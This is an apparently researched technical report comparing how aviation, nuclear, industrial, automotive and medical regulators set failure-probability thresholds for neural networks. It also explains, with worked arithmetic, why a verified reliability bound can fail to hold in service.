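| Document | Date | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | Machine learning that assists people or acts under their oversight |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Proposal, comments until 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
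| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | In preparation | Links the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Planned for 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard | Supervised learning completed before the system enters service |

A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is EASA's formal proposal for a rule. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month comment period for the first one. The proposal covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which can act automatically while a person oversees it. These levels describe how much authority the system has and are separate from the assurance levels A to E. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a system's authority and safety impact both determine how much assurance it needs.

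Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3, at which people intervene rarely or not at all. EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current roadmap. The "comment-response document" published with it is a form for submitting comments and does not contain EASA's answers. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for individual branches of aviation, which is the purpose of the second NPA. EASA did not include that NPA when it listed its recent work for Asian and Pacific authorities the same month.

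Proposed Issue 03 keeps the quantitative approach, at least for generalisation. Christensen and colleagues report that EASA has split its objective on generalisation bounds in two, so that companies have to address generalisation beforehand and then verify it on the finished model. Theoretical bounds are still too loose for the first part when networks are large. The second part suits companies that can measure performance directly or check every case. Christensen and colleagues argue that their Safety Nets satisfy the second part without statistics.

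EASA's summaries of the two drafts do not mention the limit on levels A and B, so a company cannot assume that EASA has removed it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a change that could weaken the limit's effect. If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set minimum.

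For example, a network that warns pilots about other aircraft would normally require level B, because its worst failure condition is hazardous. A one-step reduction would bring it to level C, within the limit in Issue 02. The argument for the reduction is strongest for small aircraft that have no traffic warnings, because even an imperfect system could prevent collisions. It is weaker if pilots come to rely on the warnings and look outside less often. EASA maintains that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so a company would have to show that the benefit outweighs such effects.

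### The joint industry standard

Authorities often recognise an industry standard as an acceptable way to comply with their rules, as they do with DO-178C for software. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and SAE, its US counterpart, are jointly writing one for machine learning through their committees WG-114 and G-34. It will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

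The committees first examined where existing standards fail to cover machine learning and published the result as a statement of concerns. The draft standard, "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI", went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development. On 2 October 2026, EUROCAE's website listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

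According to EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2025), the first edition of the standard will concentrate on supervised learning "off board", which means that developers train the network on labelled examples before they install it. This description fits a runway detector with fixed weights, but not a network that keeps learning in flight or one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The committees plan to address other techniques later, so EASA's latest concept paper already covers more than the first edition will.

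Companies are already using the draft standard. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) draws on the draft and EASA's concept paper for a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. Christensen and colleagues also describe earlier work on a collision avoidance system that combines networks with a table. The team behind that earlier work organised its evidence around the objectives of the future standard and proposed comparing the system with the table instead of estimating a failure rate.

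### The United States and the United Kingdom

The FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, published in July 2024, sets out principles and planned work but no method like EASA's nine steps. It distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour is fixed when it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, gain experience and rely on industry standards where possible. The FAA is a full member of EUROCAE, so the joint standard could bring the American and European approaches closer.

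Until such a standard is available, an American company has to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project. The FAA's limits per flight hour and its single-failure rule still apply.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has made its own rules since the country left EASA at the end of 2020. It has adopted five general principles for AI, which cover safety and robustness, transparency, accountability, fairness and the ability to contest decisions. The principles do not include a failure probability for neural networks.

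The UK's Military Aviation Authority, which issued a notice on AI in October 2025, relies on safety cases. Those responsible for an aircraft must argue, with evidence, that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. An estimated failure probability can be part of the argument, but an acceptable figure is not enough if another measure, such as a second sensor, would reduce the risk further at reasonable cost.

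### Approval by process or by numerical test

The committees behind ED-324 favour approving a network based on how it was developed, and Dmitriev and colleagues do the same for their sign reader. They argue first that testing cannot support the strictest targets and that its results depend on which pictures are used. An inspector who examines how a company collected its data may notice that it has no pictures of snow, which a laboratory would miss if it tested the network on similar data.

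The main evidence for this approach comes from ordinary software. Levy and Perl argue for verifiable risk thresholds in AI regulation by citing the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. But DO-178 contains no failure rate for software, so its success is better evidence for a strict process than for a numerical test.

The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified. The main mistakes were in the design and the safety assessment, not the code. DO-178C is good at ensuring that software meets its requirements but does little to correct bad requirements. This is a serious weakness for neural networks, because their training data take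 the place of detailed requirements.

Levy and Perl, who use a pass-or-fail limit, and Durand and colleagues, who use black-box testing, favour accepting networks on numerical criteria. The argument for this is that developers release a network knowing it will sometimes be wrong, so an authority that approves it without asking how often is accepting a risk of unknown size.

Approval by process also has no track record yet with neural networks. Decades of service experience support DO-178C, but learning assurance is new, and nobody knows how often networks developed under it fail. A company could document its data, training and verification perfectly and still produce a network that misses one runway in 100.

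EASA's combination of probability estimates and process requirements seems sensible for targets of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. At these levels, a company can test the estimate, and the process requirements address conditions that its test data may lack. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, neither approach currently provides enough evidence for a network that interprets images. Functions with few inputs and a complete specification, such as collision avoidance, are the exception.

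### Approvals so far

No authority appears to have publicly reported approving a neural network for a level A or B function on a certified aircraft. Christensen and colleagues say that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with existing processes up to level C in selected cases, including the sign reader. These cases are research projects, and showing compatibility with a process does not amount to approval.

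EASA's special conditions show that companies have applied for approval of systems with learned components, but not that any application succeeded. In September 2026, EASA still described AI for assisting aircrews as something industry was exploring. Ryan reports that companies demonstrated cockpit AI systems at the agency's conference in Cologne that month.

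## Thresholds in nuclear, industrial, automotive and medical regulation

Industrial and nuclear safety rules have used a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand as a threshold for decades, whereas aviation authorities have no fixed pass mark of 0.9999 for neural networks. The 10⁻⁴ figure is the boundary between the two strictest grades of industrial safety equipment, and the lowest failure probability that the UK's nuclear regulator expects anyone to justify for a single computer-based safety system. Both rules long predate proposals to use neural networks for such work.

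### Industrial safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for equipment that has to act no more than once a year and another for equipment that acts more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
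|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A probability of exactly 10⁻⁴ per demand still belongs to SIL 3, and SIL 4 starts just below it.

The risk at the plant determines which level a system needs. Suppose the pressure in a reactor gets too high once in ten years on average, and the owner will accept an explosion no more than once in 100,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on one demand in 10,000:

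0.1 per year × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per year.

The same 10⁻⁴ does not even reach SIL 1 on the hourly scale, where it means 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. A runway detector would be on that scale if the standard applied to aircraft, because it acts far more than once a year. With four approaches a day and one miss in 10,000, it would fail about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour and fall just short of SIL 1.

Engineers calculate from component data whether the hardware meets its range. For software, the standard mainly prescribes techniques, and the list gets stricter with each level. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) doubt that anyone can control reliability this way. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a study group that advised the British nuclear industry, they say that relaxing the development process for less critical software generally has an unpredictable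 effect on its failure rate. They saw evidence that typical industrial control systems achieve SIL 1, but expected SIL 3 to require special measures, if it is possible at all.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treats AI as a fault-correction technique and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards in full to Class I. Class II does not allow this, but developers can identify other methods that give the system the properties it needs. No such methods are known for Class III. A runway detector would be in Class II at best, because nobody can write the detailed requirements that existing standards assume. The report is informative, so it imposes no requirements and sets no failure probability for a network. The standards bodies have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC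 TS 22440, meant to include requirements as well as guidance and examples.

### The British limit for one computer system

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest probability of failure that an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system. The guide allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves, but the 2008 version had the same limit and reservation.

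The limit dates from 1991, when, according to Littlewood and colleagues, the regulator judged that a safety system's software could count as better than 10⁻⁴ if it fully met a special procedure. The regulator thought that nobody could practicably demonstrate 10⁻⁵, partly because mathematical proof methods were not yet ready for industrial use. Those methods have improved a great deal since then, but the limit has not changed.

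ONR links the permitted claim to the safety class of the system.

| Safety class | Claim ONR accepts initially | Lowest claim with further evidence | IEC 61508 techniques expected initially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | SIL 4 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | SIL 1 |

ONR expects SIL 4 techniques for a claimed probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, although that figure falls in the SIL 3 range. An operator without a robust justification may claim a probability no lower than about 0.3, so the plant has to be safe even if the computer fails on almost one demand in three.

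To claim less than that, the operator has to provide two kinds of evidence. The first, "production excellence", is evidence that the supplier followed recognised standards, managed quality well and tested every function. The second, independent confidence building, comes from people with no connection to the supplier, who examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. For class 1 systems, they analyse the source code. ONR also suggests running a class 1 reactor system on site for about a year before the reactor starts up. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, look for similar errors elsewhere, restore confidence in the production process and repeat enough of the independent checks.

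Statistical tests are part of this evidence. ONR cites about 46,000 tests without a failure for a claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, as the zero-failure rule gives. For the probabilistic model of the whole plant, however, operators normally use best estimates at 50% confidence, which take only about 7,000 tests for the same claim. The same 46,000 tests without a failure therefore give an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50%.

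ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on non-statistical evidence, with statistics in support. Nuclear regulators from several countries take a similar view in a common position that ONR publishes, saying it is widely accepted that a safety assessment cannot be limited to testing and verifying the finished code.

### Sizewell B

The best-known application of these rules is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the English coast that started up in 1995. Its primary protection system, which shuts down the reactor in an emergency, is computer-based. A minister had told Parliament that the reactor would also have a non-computerised secondary system (Hansard, 1989). The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and roughly as much configuration data, and its four channels ran identical copies of the software.

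The regulator's 1991 judgement would have allowed a claim of about 10⁻⁴ for the software, but the safety case relied on a more modest figure. Littlewood and colleagues give the required probability of failure on demand as 10⁻³ for the computer-based system and 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired one. They explain that the plant's overall risk was fairly insensitive to the reliability of individual control systems because other equipment could make up for a failure. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that the claims for both systems were limited by the rates assigned to common-mode failures, in which several channels fail for the same reason, rather than by worn-out parts.

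Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a plan to run the statistical tests in the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands to support the 10⁻³ claim at 99% confidence. The zero-failure rule requires about 4,600 demands for that claim.

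Each test took about five minutes on average, so 5,000 tests run one after another take 17 days. The 46,000 tests needed for 10⁻⁴ would have taken about 160 days, which is slow but possible, and the 460,000 needed for 10⁻⁵ would have taken more than four years.

A reactor protection system suits this kind of test unusually well. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so every test can start from the same state and one result does not affect the next. Passing is also easy to judge, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. A runway detector with a tracker has neither advantage. A protection system that shut down the reactor at every opportunity would pass all 5,000 tests, but Littlewood and colleagues mention a separate requirement that the system rarely shut down the reactor without need.

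The testers had the hardware for only one component of the system. Bishop and Povyakalo later worked out what such partial tests say about a complete system, without assuming that its components fail independently. At a confidence level of 1 − α, the upper limit is

ln(1/α) / N_min,

where N_min is the smallest total number of tests on any group of components that could disable the system by failing together. Suppose three different programs vote on each decision, so that the system fails if two of them are wrong, and each passes 2,500 tests. Any two programs then have 5,000 tests between them, and the limit at 99% confidence is 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the three programs are identical copies that receive the same inputs, a test of one is a test of all. All 7,500 tests count, and the limit falls to 6.1 × 10⁻⁴. Three different programs may well be safer in practice, but these tests do not prove it,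 because in the worst case two of them share a fault that the third one's tests cannot reveal.

### Why Sizewell B has a second system without a computer

The reactor needed a combined failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

According to ONR, the safety case justified multiplying the two figures on the grounds that the secondary system was simple hardware. ONR considers it still an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough for this. Littlewood and colleagues suggest assuming that a second, different program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Under that assumption, a computer-based secondary system would have brought the total down to only about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times too high.

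The question came up again when EDF and AREVA sought approval for a newer reactor, the UK EPR. ONR reported that the companies responded to the regulator's concerns by offering to add a backup that is not computer-based and to claim less reliability for the computer-based systems. Before ONR would close the issue, the companies also had to justify the revised figures for each protection system and for the systems in combination.

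Two neural networks would face at least the same objection, because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. ONR also warns its inspectors about operators who combine many weak systems. Five systems that each fail on 30% of demands would all fail on only 0.24% of demands if their failures were independent. ONR wants operators to claim a combined failure probability no lower than about 10% for such minor systems in one accident sequence.

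### What the nuclear rules mean for a neural network

ONR's guide has no section on machine learning, but several of its expectations would be hard for a neural network to meet. One is source code analysis, which reveals little about what a network has learned. ONR also expects reliability claims to account for novelty, and new assessment techniques to be supported by especially thorough evidence. A certificate from a tool such as RoMA would presumably need such evidence before ONR gave it much weight.

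The tests rest on the assumption that engineers can remove every fault they find. If the Sizewell B software had failed a test, the engineers would have corrected it and started testing again from zero. Developers of a neural network usually expect it to keep making some errors, so even a network with an error rate below the limit could easily fail a test that allows no errors.

ONR has commissioned work on how it could allow AI in nuclear operations. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, lists much the same obstacles as the aviation literature, including missing specifications and the limits of testing. Adelard mostly considers models that do not learn in service, because it is probably infeasible in most cases to show that every future change is safe.

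Adelard recommends analysing the whole system around the AI, including its operators, before the AI component itself. The plant would then use AI only where it can tolerate the uncertainty about the AI's reliability. This fits the existing rule that only 0.3 may be claimed for a computer without a special justification. Under that rule, a network could be useful for predicting when a pump needs maintenance, but not for shutting down the reactor unless another system provided nearly all the protection. Adelard's earlier work for ONR dates from 2020. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators jointly published considerations for developing AI systems.

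### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, one of two safety standards that carmakers use for different kinds of failure, covers faults such as a broken memory chip or a programming error. It grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, and for D, the strictest, it gives a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. As in aviation, the target does not apply to programming errors, which developers have to prevent through their development process.

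A neural network that processes camera images can miss a pedestrian even when all the hardware works and the code is correct. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits. Under the standard, the developer defines an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, for example that the automated car must cause no more harm than human drivers do, and uses it to determine how much testing is needed. The standard does not set a value for the criterion.

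ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the two standards to AI. The August 2024 draft has one clause on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments and another on designing metrics and thresholds. It also covers data collection on the road and renewed approval after retraining. None of the three documents appears to set a failure probability for a neural network, so the carmaker has to derive one.

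UN vehicle rules also mostly do not set numerical limits on failure rates. Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. An activated system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation offers models of a competent and careful human driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. In one case, the modelled driver needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising the danger. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the car, but they do not require a particular failure probability. The UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt a broader regulation for automated driving in June 2026. That regulation likewise relies on a safety case, audits, tests and in-service reports.

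In its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the EU gives an indicative limit that manufacturers could consider, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on current accident data. By the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that this limit is met takes 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 kilometres per hour.

The limit applies to the vehicle, but one can work back from it to a network. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, one miss in ten is fatal, and the manufacturer reserves a tenth of the limit for such accidents. The network may then miss pedestrians with a probability p such that

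10⁻³ × p × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸, so p = 10⁻⁴.

In this example the network needs a success probability of 0.9999 per pedestrian. On roads where pedestrians step out ten times as often, it would need 0.99999.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, has manufacturers assume that their software will fail, so they don't have to estimate a failure probability. They classify the software by how badly a patient could be hurt after accounting for other safeguards, and the class determines how strict the development process has to be. ISO 14971, a companion standard on risk management, lets manufacturers decide which risks are acceptable.

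Regulators set or agree thresholds for individual devices, and these can be far below 0.9999. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects an eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. The trial enrolled 900 patients. Its designers decided in advance that the system had to detect more than 85% of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5% of patients without the disease. It achieved about 87% and 90%. Missing one case in eight would be unacceptable for an automatic landing system, but it was evidently acceptable for a screening test that patients can repeat, many of whom would otherwise have had no examination.

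The EU's AI Act is similarly open. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum and does not require a confidence level with the declared figure.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Like aircraft, they have their own EU rules, which must take account of the Act.

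Shipping guidance is of little help with this question. *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), from the ship certifier Bureau Veritas, recommends that developers define the conditions in which a system may operate and plan a fallback for when it leaves them. But it excludes machine learning that forms part of a larger system, where a designer would need to convert a network's error rate into a failure rate for the ship.

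In most of the regimes in the table, the strictest threshold applies to hardware or to a complete system, and the developer has to work out what it means for a neural network.

| Regime | Unit | Strictest figure | Does it apply to software? | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial equipment (IEC 61508) | Per demand or per hour | SIL 4: 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | Mainly through prescribed techniques | Technical report sorts them into three classes, with no figure |
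| UK nuclear safety systems | Per demand or per year | 10⁻⁴ for one computer-based system | Yes, together with hardware | No separate section in the guide; consultants advise making the wider system tolerate failures |
| Car faults (ISO 26262) | Per hour | 10⁻⁸ | No, only to random hardware failures | ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the standard |
| Car performance limits (ISO 21448) | Chosen by the developer | None fixed | Yes | Covered, with thresholds set by the developer |
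| UN Regulation No. 157 | None | No failure rate | Through audits and tests | Judged as part of the car |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Deaths per hour | 10⁻⁷, as an indication | As part of the vehicle | No separate figure |
| Medical software (IEC 62304) | None | None; software counts as certain to fail | Yes, through the development process | Thresholds set for individual devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Chosen by the provider | None | Yes, for high-risk AI | Provider declares an "appropriate" accuracy |

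## Why a verified bound can fail to hold in service

A developer who meets a regulator's threshold has shown something about a test or a proof. Suppose engineers ran a runway detector on 29,956 randomly chosen approaches without a miss and concluded, at 95% confidence, that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. An airline will want to conclude that the detector in its aircraft will miss no more than one runway in 10,000. That conclusion needs five more premises:

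1. The approaches in service resemble those in the test, both in kind and in proportion.
2. The operational design domain describes the intended conditions correctly, and the aircraft stays inside it.
3. The label or property that the engineers checked captures what matters for safety.
4. The software on the aircraft behaves like the model that the engineers tested.
5. Nobody has changed the network, the equipment around it or the way crews use it since the test.

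The 95% confidence level offers no protection if one of the premises is false.

### How each premise has failed

A network can lose accuracy even on new data collected to match the original test conditions. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, trying to follow the original collection procedures closely. Image classifiers lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and between 11 and 14 on the new ImageNet set, which the researchers attributed mainly to slightly harder pictures. Accuracy falls further when the data change more. In WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests for such changes, a network that detects tumours in tissue images was wrong on 6.8% of images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on 29.7% from a new hospital. These error rates are far above 10⁻⁴, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴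 doubles if it rises by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The failure rate can also rise when only the mix of conditions changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car meets adverse conditions in 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. If the car failed only in adverse conditions, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ measured in summer would become about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ in winter, even though the car handled each kind of scenario as before.

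The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but it flew outside the domain for which engineers had designed that software. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number became too large for the space the program reserved for it. The rocket broke up less than a minute after its first launch in 1996. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, put the probability that this version of the software would destroy the rocket at 100%.

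A domain can also be wrong from the start. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Aviation developers have little guidance on how to avoid such omissions. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA requires an operational design domain but doesn't prescribe a method for defining one. They applied their own method to a collision avoidance system and defined a more detailed domain than others had for the same use. The term can cause confusion because carmakers use it for the operating conditions of the whole vehicle, while EASA uses it for those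 of the part that contains the trained model.

A network can also predict its label well when the label is a poor measure of what matters. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients it selected, and the researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise this to 46.5%. More tests against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, if a test of a runway detector counts only missed runways, it leaves out taxiways that the network reports as runways.

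In conventional software, differences between the mathematical model and the deployed code have caused deaths. The Patriot air defence system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer stored one tenth as a slightly shortened binary number. The resulting error shifted the area in which the radar looked for an incoming missile by 55 metres after eight hours of continuous running, and by 687 metres after 100 hours. In 1991, a battery that had run for that long failed to intercept a missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

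A verified bound can also fail because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) considers two attacks that exploit this difference, and in one of them the attacker can choose the network's inputs but cannot change the network. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a verifier's bound can be correct for the exact result but wrong for the result computed in deployment, even for a program that only adds a list of numbers. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed computer may add the numbers in a different order. Fixed-point arithmetic, in which engineers can limit the rounding error, is one possible remedy.

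Finally, a test result may no longer hold after the software is updated. In October 2021, Tesla sent new software to cars whose owners were trying out its driver assistance system. Some of the cars then gave false collision warnings or braked without reason, and Tesla recalled 11,704 vehicles. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues (2023) asked two versions of the language model GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version.

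Operators can also change a system without modifying the network. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of a safeguard that should disengage a network's perception when the vehicle's position deviates too far, but that later allows a larger deviation than its designers specified. The paper recommends that operators keep counting failures by the original limit. If they used the looser one, the records could show no more failures than before even though the risk had grown.

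### The arithmetic of doubt

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that at least one premise is false, and that the detector would then miss one runway in 100. The probability of a miss on the next approach is

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴,

which is twice the target. The doubt contributes as much as the verified bound. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, write the general formula as

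p_L · q_L + (1 − p_L) · q_H,

where q_L is the claimed limit, p_L is the probability that the claim is true, and q_H is the highest failure probability that the assessor considers possible if it is false. The effect is far greater for strict targets. With 99% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and a failure probability of 10⁻³ if the claim is wrong, the formula gives about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure.

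The table shows which improvements help the runway detector.

| Verified bound | Chance that a premise is false | Failure probability in that case | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Tightening the bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ takes ten times as many test approaches, and another tenfold increase barely improves the overall figure. The last row reaches the same overall figure as the second by limiting the failure rate if the main claim is false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls this a backup claim and uses it to explain why regulators like to see evidence that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. Engineers could deliberately test the detector outside its domain,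 for example in snow or with a dirty lens, and show that it still finds 999 runways out of 1,000.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor who cannot limit q_H at all and has to assume that the system always fails if the claim is wrong. If x is the doubt and y the claimed limit, the probability of failure is then at most

x + y − xy.

To support an overall figure of 10⁻³ with a claim of 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. An overall figure of 10⁻⁴ likewise requires 99.991% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵. An overall figure of 10⁻⁵ would require more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would ever express that much confidence or be believed if they did.

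They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a nuclear research project. Three thought it very unreliable. The others were about 90% confident that it failed on fewer than one demand in 100, yet their answers implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because they saw a small chance of a much higher failure rate. Safety assessors often allow for this by claiming less than the evidence suggests. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, doubts about how the supplier had developed the Sizewell B software led to a claim ten times weaker than the original judgement.

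### Where the 1% could come from

The 1% in the example did not come from a test, and some safety researchers doubt that such numbers mean anything. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) found little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

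Graydon and Holloway also changed the inputs of published examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible. In one example, the argument that a system is safe depends on a complete list of hazards. Lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01% only reduced the calculated confidence in safety from about 90.0% to 86.4%. Another method averages the confidence in the parts of an argument. Two parts at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the 95% part into ten pieces, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

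Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that assessors should check the logic of an argument before calculating anything. At that stage, they would have rejected an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. Their method multiplies confidence in the list by confidence in the rest of the argument, so if confidence in the list falls from 99.9% to 85%, the result falls from 89.9% to 76.5%. They accept that the inputs are subjective judgements and that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on calculated risks while engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold.

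The reply deals with the implausible examples, but does not show that assessors who say "99%" are right 99% of the time. History could provide some evidence, and Bishop and colleagues (2024) suggest studying how often past safety claims were wrong and by how much. For instance, the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. A record of such cases would still have to include the claims that held, and few of the cases would concern neural networks.

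Assessors can avoid part of this difficulty by working backwards from the target to the amount of doubt it allows. Suppose the engineers test twice as much and support a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If a false premise would mean a failure probability of 10⁻², the total failure probability stays within 10⁻⁴ only if the doubt is no more than about 0.5%. When a conclusion needs every premise, the total doubt is at most the sum of the doubts about each premise, a rule that Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend for some kinds of argument. Dividing 0.5% equally among five premises allows 0.1% for each. An assessor may not know whether the doubt about the domain description is 1% or 5%, but can often tell that it is more than 0.1%.

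### What service data can repair

A badly wrong claim shows up quickly if people notice the failures. A detector that misses one runway in 100 has only about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 approaches without a miss. After such a run, the most worrying remaining possibility is that the detector misses about one runway in 1,000, since such a detector could have passed with some luck. Even under this worst-case assumption, the overall probability in the example falls from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.04 × 10⁻⁴.

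An assessor needs a longer accident-free record if the initial doubt is larger or the target stricter. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 80% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁵ needs 1,000 demands without an accident to believe even a figure of 10⁻⁴. That figure then falls gradually towards 10⁻⁵ as the record grows.

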